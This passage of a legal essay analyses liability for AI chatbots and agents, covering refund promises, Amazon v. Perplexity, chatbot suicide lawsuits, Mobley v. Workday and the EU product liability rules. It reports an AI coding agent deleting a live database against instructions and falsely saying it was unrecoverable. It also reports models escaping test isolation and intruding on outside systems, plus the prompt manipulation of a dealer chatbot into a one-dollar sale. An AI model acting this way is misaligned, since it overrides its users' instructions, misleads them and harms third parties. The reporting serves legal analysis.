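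Under the rule in the Air Canada case, the customer can claim only the loss that the false information caused. They were already too late for a refund, so a correct answer would have saved them only the $20. If they had asked on day 29 and the bot had wrongly said that returns were open for 60 days, the claim would also include the lost refund, because with the right answer they could have returned the coat in time.

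A customer who wants the whole $300 has to enforce the promise itself. American law on sales of goods makes this easier because it lets the parties change an existing sale without the customer giving anything extra in return. But the change must be made in good faith, and the retailer can still argue that it was a mistake.

| Rule | What decides the dispute | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Careless information (Air Canada) | Whether the retailer was careless and the customer's trust reasonable | Retailer pays $20, otherwise the customer bears it |
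| *Quoine*, majority | Whether the people behind the shopping agent knew of the mistake or meant to exploit one | Retailer loses $120, or the customer $20 if they did |
| *Quoine*, dissent | Whether the mistake would have been obvious to a reasonable person | Probably the retailer, $120 |
| UN model law | Whether the retailer could have expected the promise, and whether the customer should have known that it did not | Probably the retailer, $120 |
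| Hangzhou court on chatbot promises | Whether the retailer used the bot to make commitments | Retailer loses $120 if it did, otherwise the promise fails |

The retailer does badly under most of these rules because the promise is believable. Shops often make exceptions for late returns, and a retailer that lets a bot handle refunds should expect it to grant one wrongly now and then. A promise of $30,000 for the same coat would fail under the dissent and the model law, and probably under the majority's test if the customer saw it before accepting.

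None of the five rules makes the agent's provider or the model's developer pay the customer directly. If the agent lied, for instance by telling the retailer's bot that the coat had arrived torn, the retailer could treat the lie as the customer's own, because under the model law's approach the customer is the person using the agent. The customer would have to return the refund and try to recover any loss from the provider, whose terms may well exclude it. The developer is usually one step further away, because a retailer typically buys its bot from a software supplier, which pays the developer for the model. The retailer therefore needs a contract that lets it pass on the $120, and hardly anyone would hire a lawyer for that sum.

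In practice, the customer's bank may decide the dispute first. Card networks let banks reverse disputed payments in a procedure called a chargeback, and one recognised ground is that a merchant promised a refund and did not pay it. The bot's written promise would be useful evidence. The bank applies the network's rules to the documents, so it does not need to decide whether the programmer's knowledge counts.

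Chargebacks help less if the agent buys the wrong thing. US law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use at $50, but use is unauthorised only if the person who used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. A customer who gave the agent the card details to buy one coat will find it hard to argue that the agent had no authority at all when it ordered 11. Visa and Mastercard launched programmes in 2025 that give AI agents their own payment credentials and let customers set spending limits. If a customer sets a $300 limit, the bank has a record that a $3,300 order exceeded it.

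### A Chevrolet for a dollar

In December 2023, a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, had a ChatGPT-based chatbot on its website. Chris Bakke, a technology entrepreneur, told it to agree with anything a customer said and to call every answer a legally binding offer. He then said he wanted a new Tahoe, a large car that cost more than $50,000, and that his budget was one dollar. The chatbot agreed. The sale never took place, and the dealership removed the chatbot after Bakke posted the exchange online.

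The episode became a popular warning about chatbots that make contracts, but the legal question is fairly easy. Bakke wrote the words of acceptance himself and knew that the dealer did not want to sell at that price. Any claim he brought would have failed under either test in *Quoine* and under Article 8 of the model law. The German judges who ruled against the cosmetic clinic also left open a different result if a user provokes a false answer.

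The case is harder if an agent does what Bakke did without its owner asking. A customer might tell an agent to find the lowest price for a Tahoe, and the agent might try hundreds of phrasings until one made the dealer's bot agree to $40,000. The customer would see only a good price. Under the *Quoine* majority's test, the dealer would have to prove that the customer or the agent's programmer knew of the mistake or intended to exploit one, and perhaps neither did. Mance's test might not help the dealer either, because $40,000 is not obviously an error.

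A court could instead examine how the agent got the price and treat the manipulation as the customer's act, since the customer benefits from it. That would extend attribution to both sides of the deal. Unless customers could recover their losses from the agent's provider, it would also be hard on them, because they cannot easily supervise an agent's negotiations.

### British guidance for businesses

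Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* on March 9, 2026. It tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent in the same way they are "responsible for what an employee does", even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer protection law can be fined up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

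One of the CMA's examples is an agent that processes refunds. The CMA advises the business to train the agent on customers' statutory rights and the business's own terms, test it before launch, have an experienced person review its conversations regularly, and correct its prompts quickly if it gets the policy wrong. This advice is more specific than anything in the Air Canada ruling, which the CMA does not cite. The advice is not legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out, but businesses have reason to follow it because the CMA can fine them.

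The comparison with employees works well for deciding who is responsible, but less well for supervision. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who write about security and technology policy, argued in a January 2025 essay that AI systems make different mistakes from people. People tend to make errors on subjects they do not know well, and often show signs of doubt, while an AI system can make an absurd error on any subject with complete confidence. Ten correct refunds by an AI agent are therefore weaker evidence that it will handle the eleventh correctly than ten by a new employee would be.

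The number of conversations reviewed also matters. Suppose a bot handles 10,000 conversations a month and wrongly grants a $300 refund in 1 percent of them. It makes 100 errors a month, totaling $30,000 in refunds. A reviewer who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has about a 39 percent chance of finding at least one error, and would have to read 299 for a 95 percent chance. The CMA asks for regular human oversight but does not specify how many conversations to review.

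Its guidance covers agents that businesses use with their customers, but not agents that customers send to businesses, which are at the centre of the main American dispute.

### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for its user. The Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of its store. Perplexity did not adopt a label that would have identified the agent and let Amazon block it, and Amazon sued in November 2025.

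Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. A trial judge granted a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit lifted it on August 4 in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026). The decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers when the Assistant shops. The judges held that the user does, with the Assistant's help. The Assistant could not be the one accessing them, because it is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity probably was not accessing them either, because its servers communicated only with the user's browser.

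Amazon argued that Perplexity should be held responsible for the Assistant's autonomous actions because Perplexity's servers directed them. The judges were reluctant to accept this, partly because the hacking law is mainly a criminal statute, and courts must read ambiguous criminal statutes narrowly. On Amazon's reading, ordinary shoppers might also have been guilty of helping Perplexity commit a crime.

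This result complicates the rule that the deployer is responsible. Perplexity offers the Assistant to the public, as Air Canada did with its chatbot, yet the court attributed the agent's visits to the customer. The UN model law would also attribute an agent's actions to the person who uses the system. Unlike Air Canada's chatbot, which spoke for the airline, the Assistant acts for the shopper. For agents, "whoever put the system into operation" can therefore mean either the company that offers the agent or the customer who uses it, so it matters whom the agent was acting for.

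The judges expressly did not decide whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, such as a claim for damages by someone the Assistant had harmed. They said the result could differ if evidence showed that Perplexity controlled the Assistant in a way that amounted to entering Amazon's servers. They also noted that Amazon could still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service.

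On September 10 the appeals court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers did. If Amazon can prove this, it may be able to reopen the question of access, because the ruling depended on how the servers communicated.

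Amazon also began blocking Muse, an AI agent from Meta, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the product. Shoppers who used Muse saw a message that access by an "unauthorized AI agent" violated conditions that Amazon's customers had agreed to. Treating the agent as the shopper's tool protected Perplexity from the hacking claim, but the message shows a drawback for consumers, since the shopper may then be the one in breach of contract. Amazon told reporters that it objected to Muse because the agent did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse cannot see passwords.

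### An agent that deletes its user's data

Attributing an agent's actions to its user gives an absurd result if the user is also the victim. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. The agent deleted his live database after he had told it to make no further changes, and wrongly reported that he could not restore it. Lemkin described the incident on X, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly apologised and promised him a refund.

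Rules on attribution, such as Article 7, determine what a person owes the other party to a deal, not what the company that supplied the agent owes its customer. Treating the deletion as Lemkin's own act would therefore not by itself have prevented him from suing Replit. His claim would have depended on whether Replit had provided the service with reasonable care, and on any limit on liability in its terms.

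Replit soon began separating its customers' development databases from their live ones, so that the agent could not damage live data in the same way. This repair is better evidence of control than the German clinic's keyword filter, because it limited what the agent could reach and did not require Replit to predict what the agent would do.

### Intrusions into strangers' computers

In 2026, AI models entered the computers of organisations unconnected to them. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking abilities. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also entered another company's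 systems during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three. Meta and Google confirmed the incidents.

In the Anthropic cases, the testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment had connected them to the internet. As is standard in such tests, the models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking. In September Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly because they discounted evidence that the systems were real.

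The public learned of the Anthropic intrusions mainly because the company searched its own records. Its first automated search covered 141,000 transcripts and missed a fourth incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A broader search of 481 million found no more. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, uncovered a separate incident. It reported on August 4 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which it had deliberately been given access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

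None of the affected organisations is publicly known to have received a payment or had a claim heard by a court, tribunal or regulator. Anthropic agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate independently with access to transcripts and staff. METR can establish what happened, but it has no power to order compensation.

The rules from the earlier disputes would give a victim only limited help. The victim has not relied on anything the model wrote and has no contract with the developer, so the law on automated contracts does not apply. The federal hacking law lets victims sue only if they lost at least $5,000 within a year and someone entered the computer intentionally. After the Amazon ruling, a victim could hardly argue that the model had the necessary intention. The developer's staff may not have had that intention either, because they believed the test was isolated.

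Negligence fits the facts better. A victim could argue that a company testing a model's ability to hack must first make sure the model cannot reach other people's computers. This argument does not depend on predicting the model's individual actions, since the danger of connecting it to the internet was the reason for isolating the test. But the victim would have to work out whether the developer or the supplier of the test environment had been careless. Many American courts also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, which might include the cost of investigating an intrusion.

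If an organisation spent $4,000 on such an investigation, that amount would be below the hacking law's threshold but within the limit of many small claims courts. To sue, the organisation would need to know who had broken in, and an intruding agent may leave no sign of which company was running it.

### AI agents as legal agents

In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, the principal. The principal is bound by what the agent does if the agent has authority to do it or appears to. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law, an influential summary by legal experts, treats computer programs as instruments rather than as agents of the people who use them.

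Calling an AI system a legal agent could make its owner less accountable. Whoever uses a tool is responsible for its output. But a human agent who exceeds their authority may be personally liable, and the principal can sometimes avoid the deal. If a retailer could argue that its bot had exceeded its authority, the customer might be left with a claim against software that has no money. To hold the retailer responsible, the customer would then have to show that the bot appeared to have authority to grant refunds.

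In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin borrow from agency law without treating AI systems as legal persons. They propose regarding AI programs as agents that create risks but have no intentions. Many legal rules do not work for such agents because they depend on what someone knew or intended. Ayres and Balkin would instead apply objective standards, such as whether the conduct was reasonable, and hold the people and companies behind the programs responsible. Their central principle is that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one.

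This approach supports Mance's dissent in *Quoine* over the majority. It would also help the victims of an intrusion, because a court would not have to find intention in the model or its developer. But it leaves open what counts as reasonable for a system that makes different mistakes from a person. A court could easily judge a human tester who broke into a stranger's server, but would find it harder to choose a person to compare with a model that did so after being told everything was simulated.

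Noam Kolt, a legal scholar at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, is more doubtful about relying on agency law. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), he accepts that it identifies the right problems. An agent knows things its principal does not, has discretion, may not be loyal, and may pass work on to other agents. But Kolt argues that the usual solutions of paying agents for good results, monitoring them and punishing misconduct may fail with AI agents, which do not respond to pay or punishment as people do and can act too fast and on too large a scale for people to watch. He therefore wants technical and legal infrastructure that lets outsiders find out which agents are operating and who is behind them. The unidentified shopping agents on Amazon and the intrusions that only a search of company records revealed both illustrate the need for it.

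### Whether control weakens as autonomy grows

The Hamm court held the German clinic responsible because it had enough influence over its chatbot. One objection is that the more an agent decides for itself, the less influence its owner has. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* raises a similar problem for contracts. People can intend to accept whatever terms a deterministic program produces, because they chose its rules. The law firm asks whether this reasoning still holds for an AI system that sets terms by its own judgement. It quotes the legal scholar L.H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithm do not show enough intention to support a contractual promise.

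The objection holds for rules that depend on what someone knew or foresaw. The *Quoine* majority's test becomes harder to apply as programmers leave more decisions to the agent, and a company could be unable to foresee a particular purchase or intrusion. If liability depended on such foresight, companies would be responsible for less as their agents became more capable.

The argument is weaker against attribution itself. Owners of an autonomous agent lose control over its individual choices but still decide whether to run it, how much money it can spend, which files it can change and whether it can reach the internet. A $300 spending limit works however the agent makes its choices. The people the agent deals with or harms have none of these controls, which is a good reason to make the owner answer first even when nobody could have predicted the action. Scholz's argument also protects an owner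 less than it seems to, since a customer who loses the contract because the owner's instructions were vague could still bring a claim for careless information.

The person the law attributes an agent's act to cannot always set these limits. A customer who uses Comet can tell the Assistant what to buy, but Perplexity designs the Assistant and its servers supply the instructions. If Perplexity offered no spending limit, the customer could prevent a bad purchase only by watching every step or not using the agent. The customer may still be the right person to answer to the shop, which has no practical way to investigate how an agent works. But between the customer and a provider that offered no limit, the provider should bear the loss, and the Ninth Circuit left that possibility open.

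## Whether the same rules fit deaths, injuries and other serious harm

Most of the small disputes involved losses that a company could refund or statements it could correct. Since 2024, American families have sued chatbot companies over suicides and other deaths. In an older suit, a job applicant accuses a software supplier of discrimination. The argument for applying the same rules to these cases has three premises:

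1. The company chose the system and controls it.
2. The harm came from the system's output.
3. The size of the harm does not change who has to answer for it.

If all three are true, a company that has to answer for a wrong fare also has to answer for a death.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people chat with invented characters, and he mostly talked to ones based on *Game of Thrones*. He became withdrawn, and a therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. In February 2024 he died by suicide, moments after exchanging messages with one of the characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, as well as its two founders and Google.

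On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed. At this stage a judge must assume the claimant's allegations are true, so the ruling shows what the law might allow but doesn't establish what happened.

The defendants argued that they had no duty to prevent a suicide. Florida law normally imposes that duty only on someone with custody of the person, such as a hospital. Conway agreed that nobody had custody of Setzer, but held that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. The Hamm court had relied on similar reasoning when it held the German clinic responsible for its chatbot.

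Conway also let the claims against Google proceed, although Google had not offered the app to the public. Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google, where the founders used to work, and that Google later supplied computing services tailored to the company's needs. If that is true, Google could be liable as the maker of a defective component, or for knowingly helping to distribute a defective product. Several companies can therefore control a system in different ways, and the premise about control does not cover this.

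### Product or speech

Product liability does not require proof of carelessness, but American courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products. They have rejected product liability claims over violence that video games allegedly inspired. Conway therefore treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, including the lack of age checks and of any way to report problems, but not for claims about the ideas the characters expressed.

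A chatbot's design is easy to separate from its words when the alleged defect concerns age checks. It is much harder when the alleged defect is the characters' human mannerisms, because any danger would then come from the way the chatbot talks. A chatbot that stutters to seem nervous, for example, does so in text.

The defendants also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the whole lawsuit because users have a right to receive the chatbot's output. This let them claim protection for the messages without calling those messages the company's own statements. Conway allowed the defendants to rely on their users' rights but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The defendants had compared the app to video games and social media without explaining why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) are speech.

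FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary from an American free speech group, calls this analysis "cursory". AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from a conservative think tank, also criticises it. The critics have a reasonable point, since readers can have an interest in receiving a text whether or not a person wrote it. But treating the output as speech would not have defeated every claim, because companies can owe damages for false statements, and a missing age check is not a statement.

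According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), Conway refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal the question early. The parties announced a settlement on January 7, 2026, but its terms are not public. Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, still listed the case as active in February, so it may have formally ended later.

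Because of the settlement, no appeals court reviewed the speech ruling, no jury considered whether the app had caused the death, and nobody had to prove where the model came from. Other developers cannot tell which design changes would have protected them. Eric Goldman, a law professor, had warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like Garcia's might give claimants "false hope". Conway's ruling, like the one in *Walters*, binds no other court.

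### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the suits that followed

Adam Raine, a California high school student, died by suicide at 16. His family sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, defective product design and negligence. The family says OpenAI had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

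If they can prove this, it would be better evidence of control than the German clinic's keyword filter. The clinic added its filter only after the false answers, whereas OpenAI would already have had the means to intervene. The American rule against using later repairs to prove negligence would therefore not apply.

In February 2026, a judge grouped *Raine* with eleven other California suits in the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) and paused them until a coordinating judge took over. OpenAI supported the grouping, and Raine's father opposed it. The original request described eight cases. Five of them involved deaths, including those of two minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

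Google faces similar claims. In March 2026 the family of a Florida man named Gavalas sued the company in what appears to be the first wrongful death case over its chatbot Gemini, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. In June the family argued that Gemini's output is not speech, according to MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026). No ruling on this argument is publicly known.

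Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) suggested that such suits might lead judges to set de facto standards. So far the suits have produced preliminary rulings and settlements, and no jury is publicly known to have decided whether a chatbot caused a death.

State governments have taken a different approach. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own states' courts on October 14, 2026, as Florida had in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims about its products. The complaints cite suicides, violence and dangerous medical advice as examples.

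The states' main claim is much like the FTC's cases against companies that oversold their AI. A state can usually prove deceptive advertising without showing that the product caused a particular death. The rule against overselling may therefore be easier to apply to dangerous products than the rule on false answers. But if a state won, none of the families would necessarily receive compensation.

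### How lawyers argue about the cause of a suicide

A claimant usually has to show that the harm was foreseeable and would not have happened without the defendant's wrong. This was simple for Moffatt, who read one false answer and then bought two tickets. A claim over a suicide may not involve a false answer. Garcia's main complaint was that the app encouraged an unhealthy attachment, which a test of the output's accuracy would not address.

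In November 2025 OpenAI argued in a court filing that Raine's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". The company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

His earlier suicidal thoughts support the argument that he might have died anyway. But they do not rule out the family's claim, because a product can make an existing danger worse. ChatGPT's referrals are evidence of an effort to prevent harm. They may also help the family, who can ask why the conversations continued after so many signs of danger.

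The parties will have to argue about whether Raine would probably have lived if ChatGPT had ended those conversations. Nobody can test this directly, so a jury would have to weigh his messages, his medical history and the opinions of psychiatrists. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article in a Minnesota law journal, causation will probably depend on the facts of each case, and it is unclear whether liability without fault covers chatbots.

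One set of conversations can also raise separate questions about what caused each death. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Adams's estate sued over the killing in state court, and Soelberg's estate sued over his suicide in federal court.

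In April 2026 the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to halt the second case. He had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). A jury could find that ChatGPT contributed to one death but not the other. In Adams's case, the jury would also have to consider whether her son's crime broke the causal link between the chatbot and her death.

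Some fatal cases look more like Moffatt's. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. If she followed the schedule and died of a seizure, her parents would not have to explain a decision to end her life. The argument would be more about whether she reasonably trusted the advice and whether OpenAI took enough care with medical questions. The Hangzhou court would have expected more of a specialised health service than of a general chatbot.

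Proving that the system's output caused the harm therefore takes much more evidence in most of these cases than in the small disputes. The difficulty depends on how the harm happened, so a death is not always harder to trace than a financial loss.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023 after employers repeatedly rejected him. Many employers use Workday's software to screen job applications. Mobley alleges that the software has a disparate impact, meaning it disadvantages people because of race, age or disability even if nobody intended this.

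Workday was not the employer, so Mobley needed another legal basis for holding it responsible. In July 2024 the federal court in San Francisco rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court found it plausible that employers had delegated their traditional task of rejecting or advancing applicants to Workday. Workday could therefore be liable as the employers' legal agent.

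Workday, unlike its software, can pay damages. Mobley's theory also adds a responsible party without excusing the employers. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the court acted partly to avoid loopholes in liability, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported the theory.

In May 2025 the court provisionally let Mobley pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants over 40. Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) called the standard for this step a "low bar". The group may include millions of people, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). HR Dive reported that Workday later argued that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin also let claims under California law proceed,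 according to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026). No court has found that the software discriminated.

A small claims tribunal would struggle with such a case because one rejection is almost no evidence of bias. Suppose a tool advances 30 percent of younger applicants but only 20 percent of equally qualified older ones. Out of 100 older applicants, it rejects 80, when an unbiased tool would have rejected 70. Ten people lost an opportunity because of the bias, but nobody knows which ten. Each rejected person has a one-in-eight chance of being among them, so none could show that bias was the probable cause of their rejection. A collective lawsuit can use records of many decisions to prove the difference in rates.

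### The European Union's new product liability rules

In the European Union, the kind of harm can affect who is liable for it. A new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Earlier products remain under rules from 1985, but developers replace their models so often that the new rules should soon cover most chatbots in use.

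The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet. The developer counts as the manufacturer, and so can a company that sells someone else's system under its own name. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

Claimants do not have to prove carelessness, but they must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if:

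- the company fails to disclose that evidence;
- the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

If the claimant has established a defect and the damage is typical of it, the court must also presume the causal link. When technical or scientific complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

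These rules would help a bereaved family find out how a developer had tested its chatbot. They might help less in explaining a suicide, because much of the difficulty is in understanding the person's life rather than the software.

Companies cannot exclude this liability in their terms of service, and a warning does not by itself make a defective product safe. Notices like those that helped the Hangzhou company would therefore offer less protection. But the directive covers only some kinds of loss:

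| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Scratches on a private car caused by a separately bought navigation app | Yes |
| The fare reduction that Moffatt lost | No, because it is purely financial |
| A business database that a coding agent deletes | No, because the data are for professional use |
| A reputation damaged by a false search summary | No |
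| A job application rejected because of bias | No |

The premise that the size of the harm doesn't matter is broadly right, but the kind of harm does matter. Moffatt's claim would fall outside the directive however much the ticket had cost. A claim for €50 of damage to private property could succeed, because the directive drops an earlier threshold of €500. A customer like Moffatt would need to rely on national law and would normally sue the deployer, whereas an injured person could sue the developer directly.

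The directive also leaves a problem similar to the one in *Garcia*, because its preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product, although its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer could argue that a chatbot's dangerous medical advice is information, like that column, and the claimant could reply that defective software produced it. No European court is known to have resolved this question under the new rules.

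The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022 for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI system's output. National law would have decided which losses counted, so the proposal could have helped people claim for discrimination and purely financial loss.

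In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect an agreement. Some governments and companies considered the proposal unnecessary alongside the AI Act and the new product liability rules. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for it, objected to the withdrawal. The proposal would probably have done little for Moffatt, who could easily show what the chatbot had said and why it mattered. It would have been more useful to a job applicant who could not see how a hiring tool worked.

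### Why the small rulings may be poor guides

Hardly anyone in the small disputes disagreed about what the AI system had said, but OpenAI and Adam Raine's family disagree about what his full chat history shows.

The small rulings also relied on little or no expert evidence. When the families' lawyers asked the San Francisco Superior Court to group the Californian cases, they told it to expect terabytes of data and many witnesses, including experts.

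Air Canada barely contested Moffatt's claim, whereas the defendants in *Garcia* argued that the output was protected speech, that the app was a service and that they had no duty to Setzer. The founders also disputed the court's power over them. A rule that a company barely opposed is weak evidence of what courts will accept when a company has millions of dollars at stake.

The low cost of the remedies may also have made the decisions easier. If Rivers was wrong about the airline's carelessness, the mistake cost the airline less than C$1,000. An award for a death could ruin a small developer or force a large one to redesign a product that hundreds of millions of people use. Judges would probably want much better evidence before finding a company careless in such a case.

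These weaknesses mainly affect the findings on carelessness, causation and loss. Attribution may carry over to serious harm unchanged, because it depends on who offered the system and whom it acted for, not on how severe the harm was. The reported defences in the suicide cases support this. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Raine's death, but did not deny that ChatGPT was its product. Conway noted in *Garcia* that a chatbot is not a person with constitutional rights, and California's Assembly Bill 316 now bars companies from blaming harm on an AI system's autonomy.

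Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies helped to build or run the system. Google denied making or distributing Character.AI, and Workday denies being the employers' agent. Rulings in low-stakes disputes offer little guidance on this because those claims were rarely worth pursuing against a second company. A bereaved family, by contrast, has a strong reason to sue every company that may have contributed to the death.
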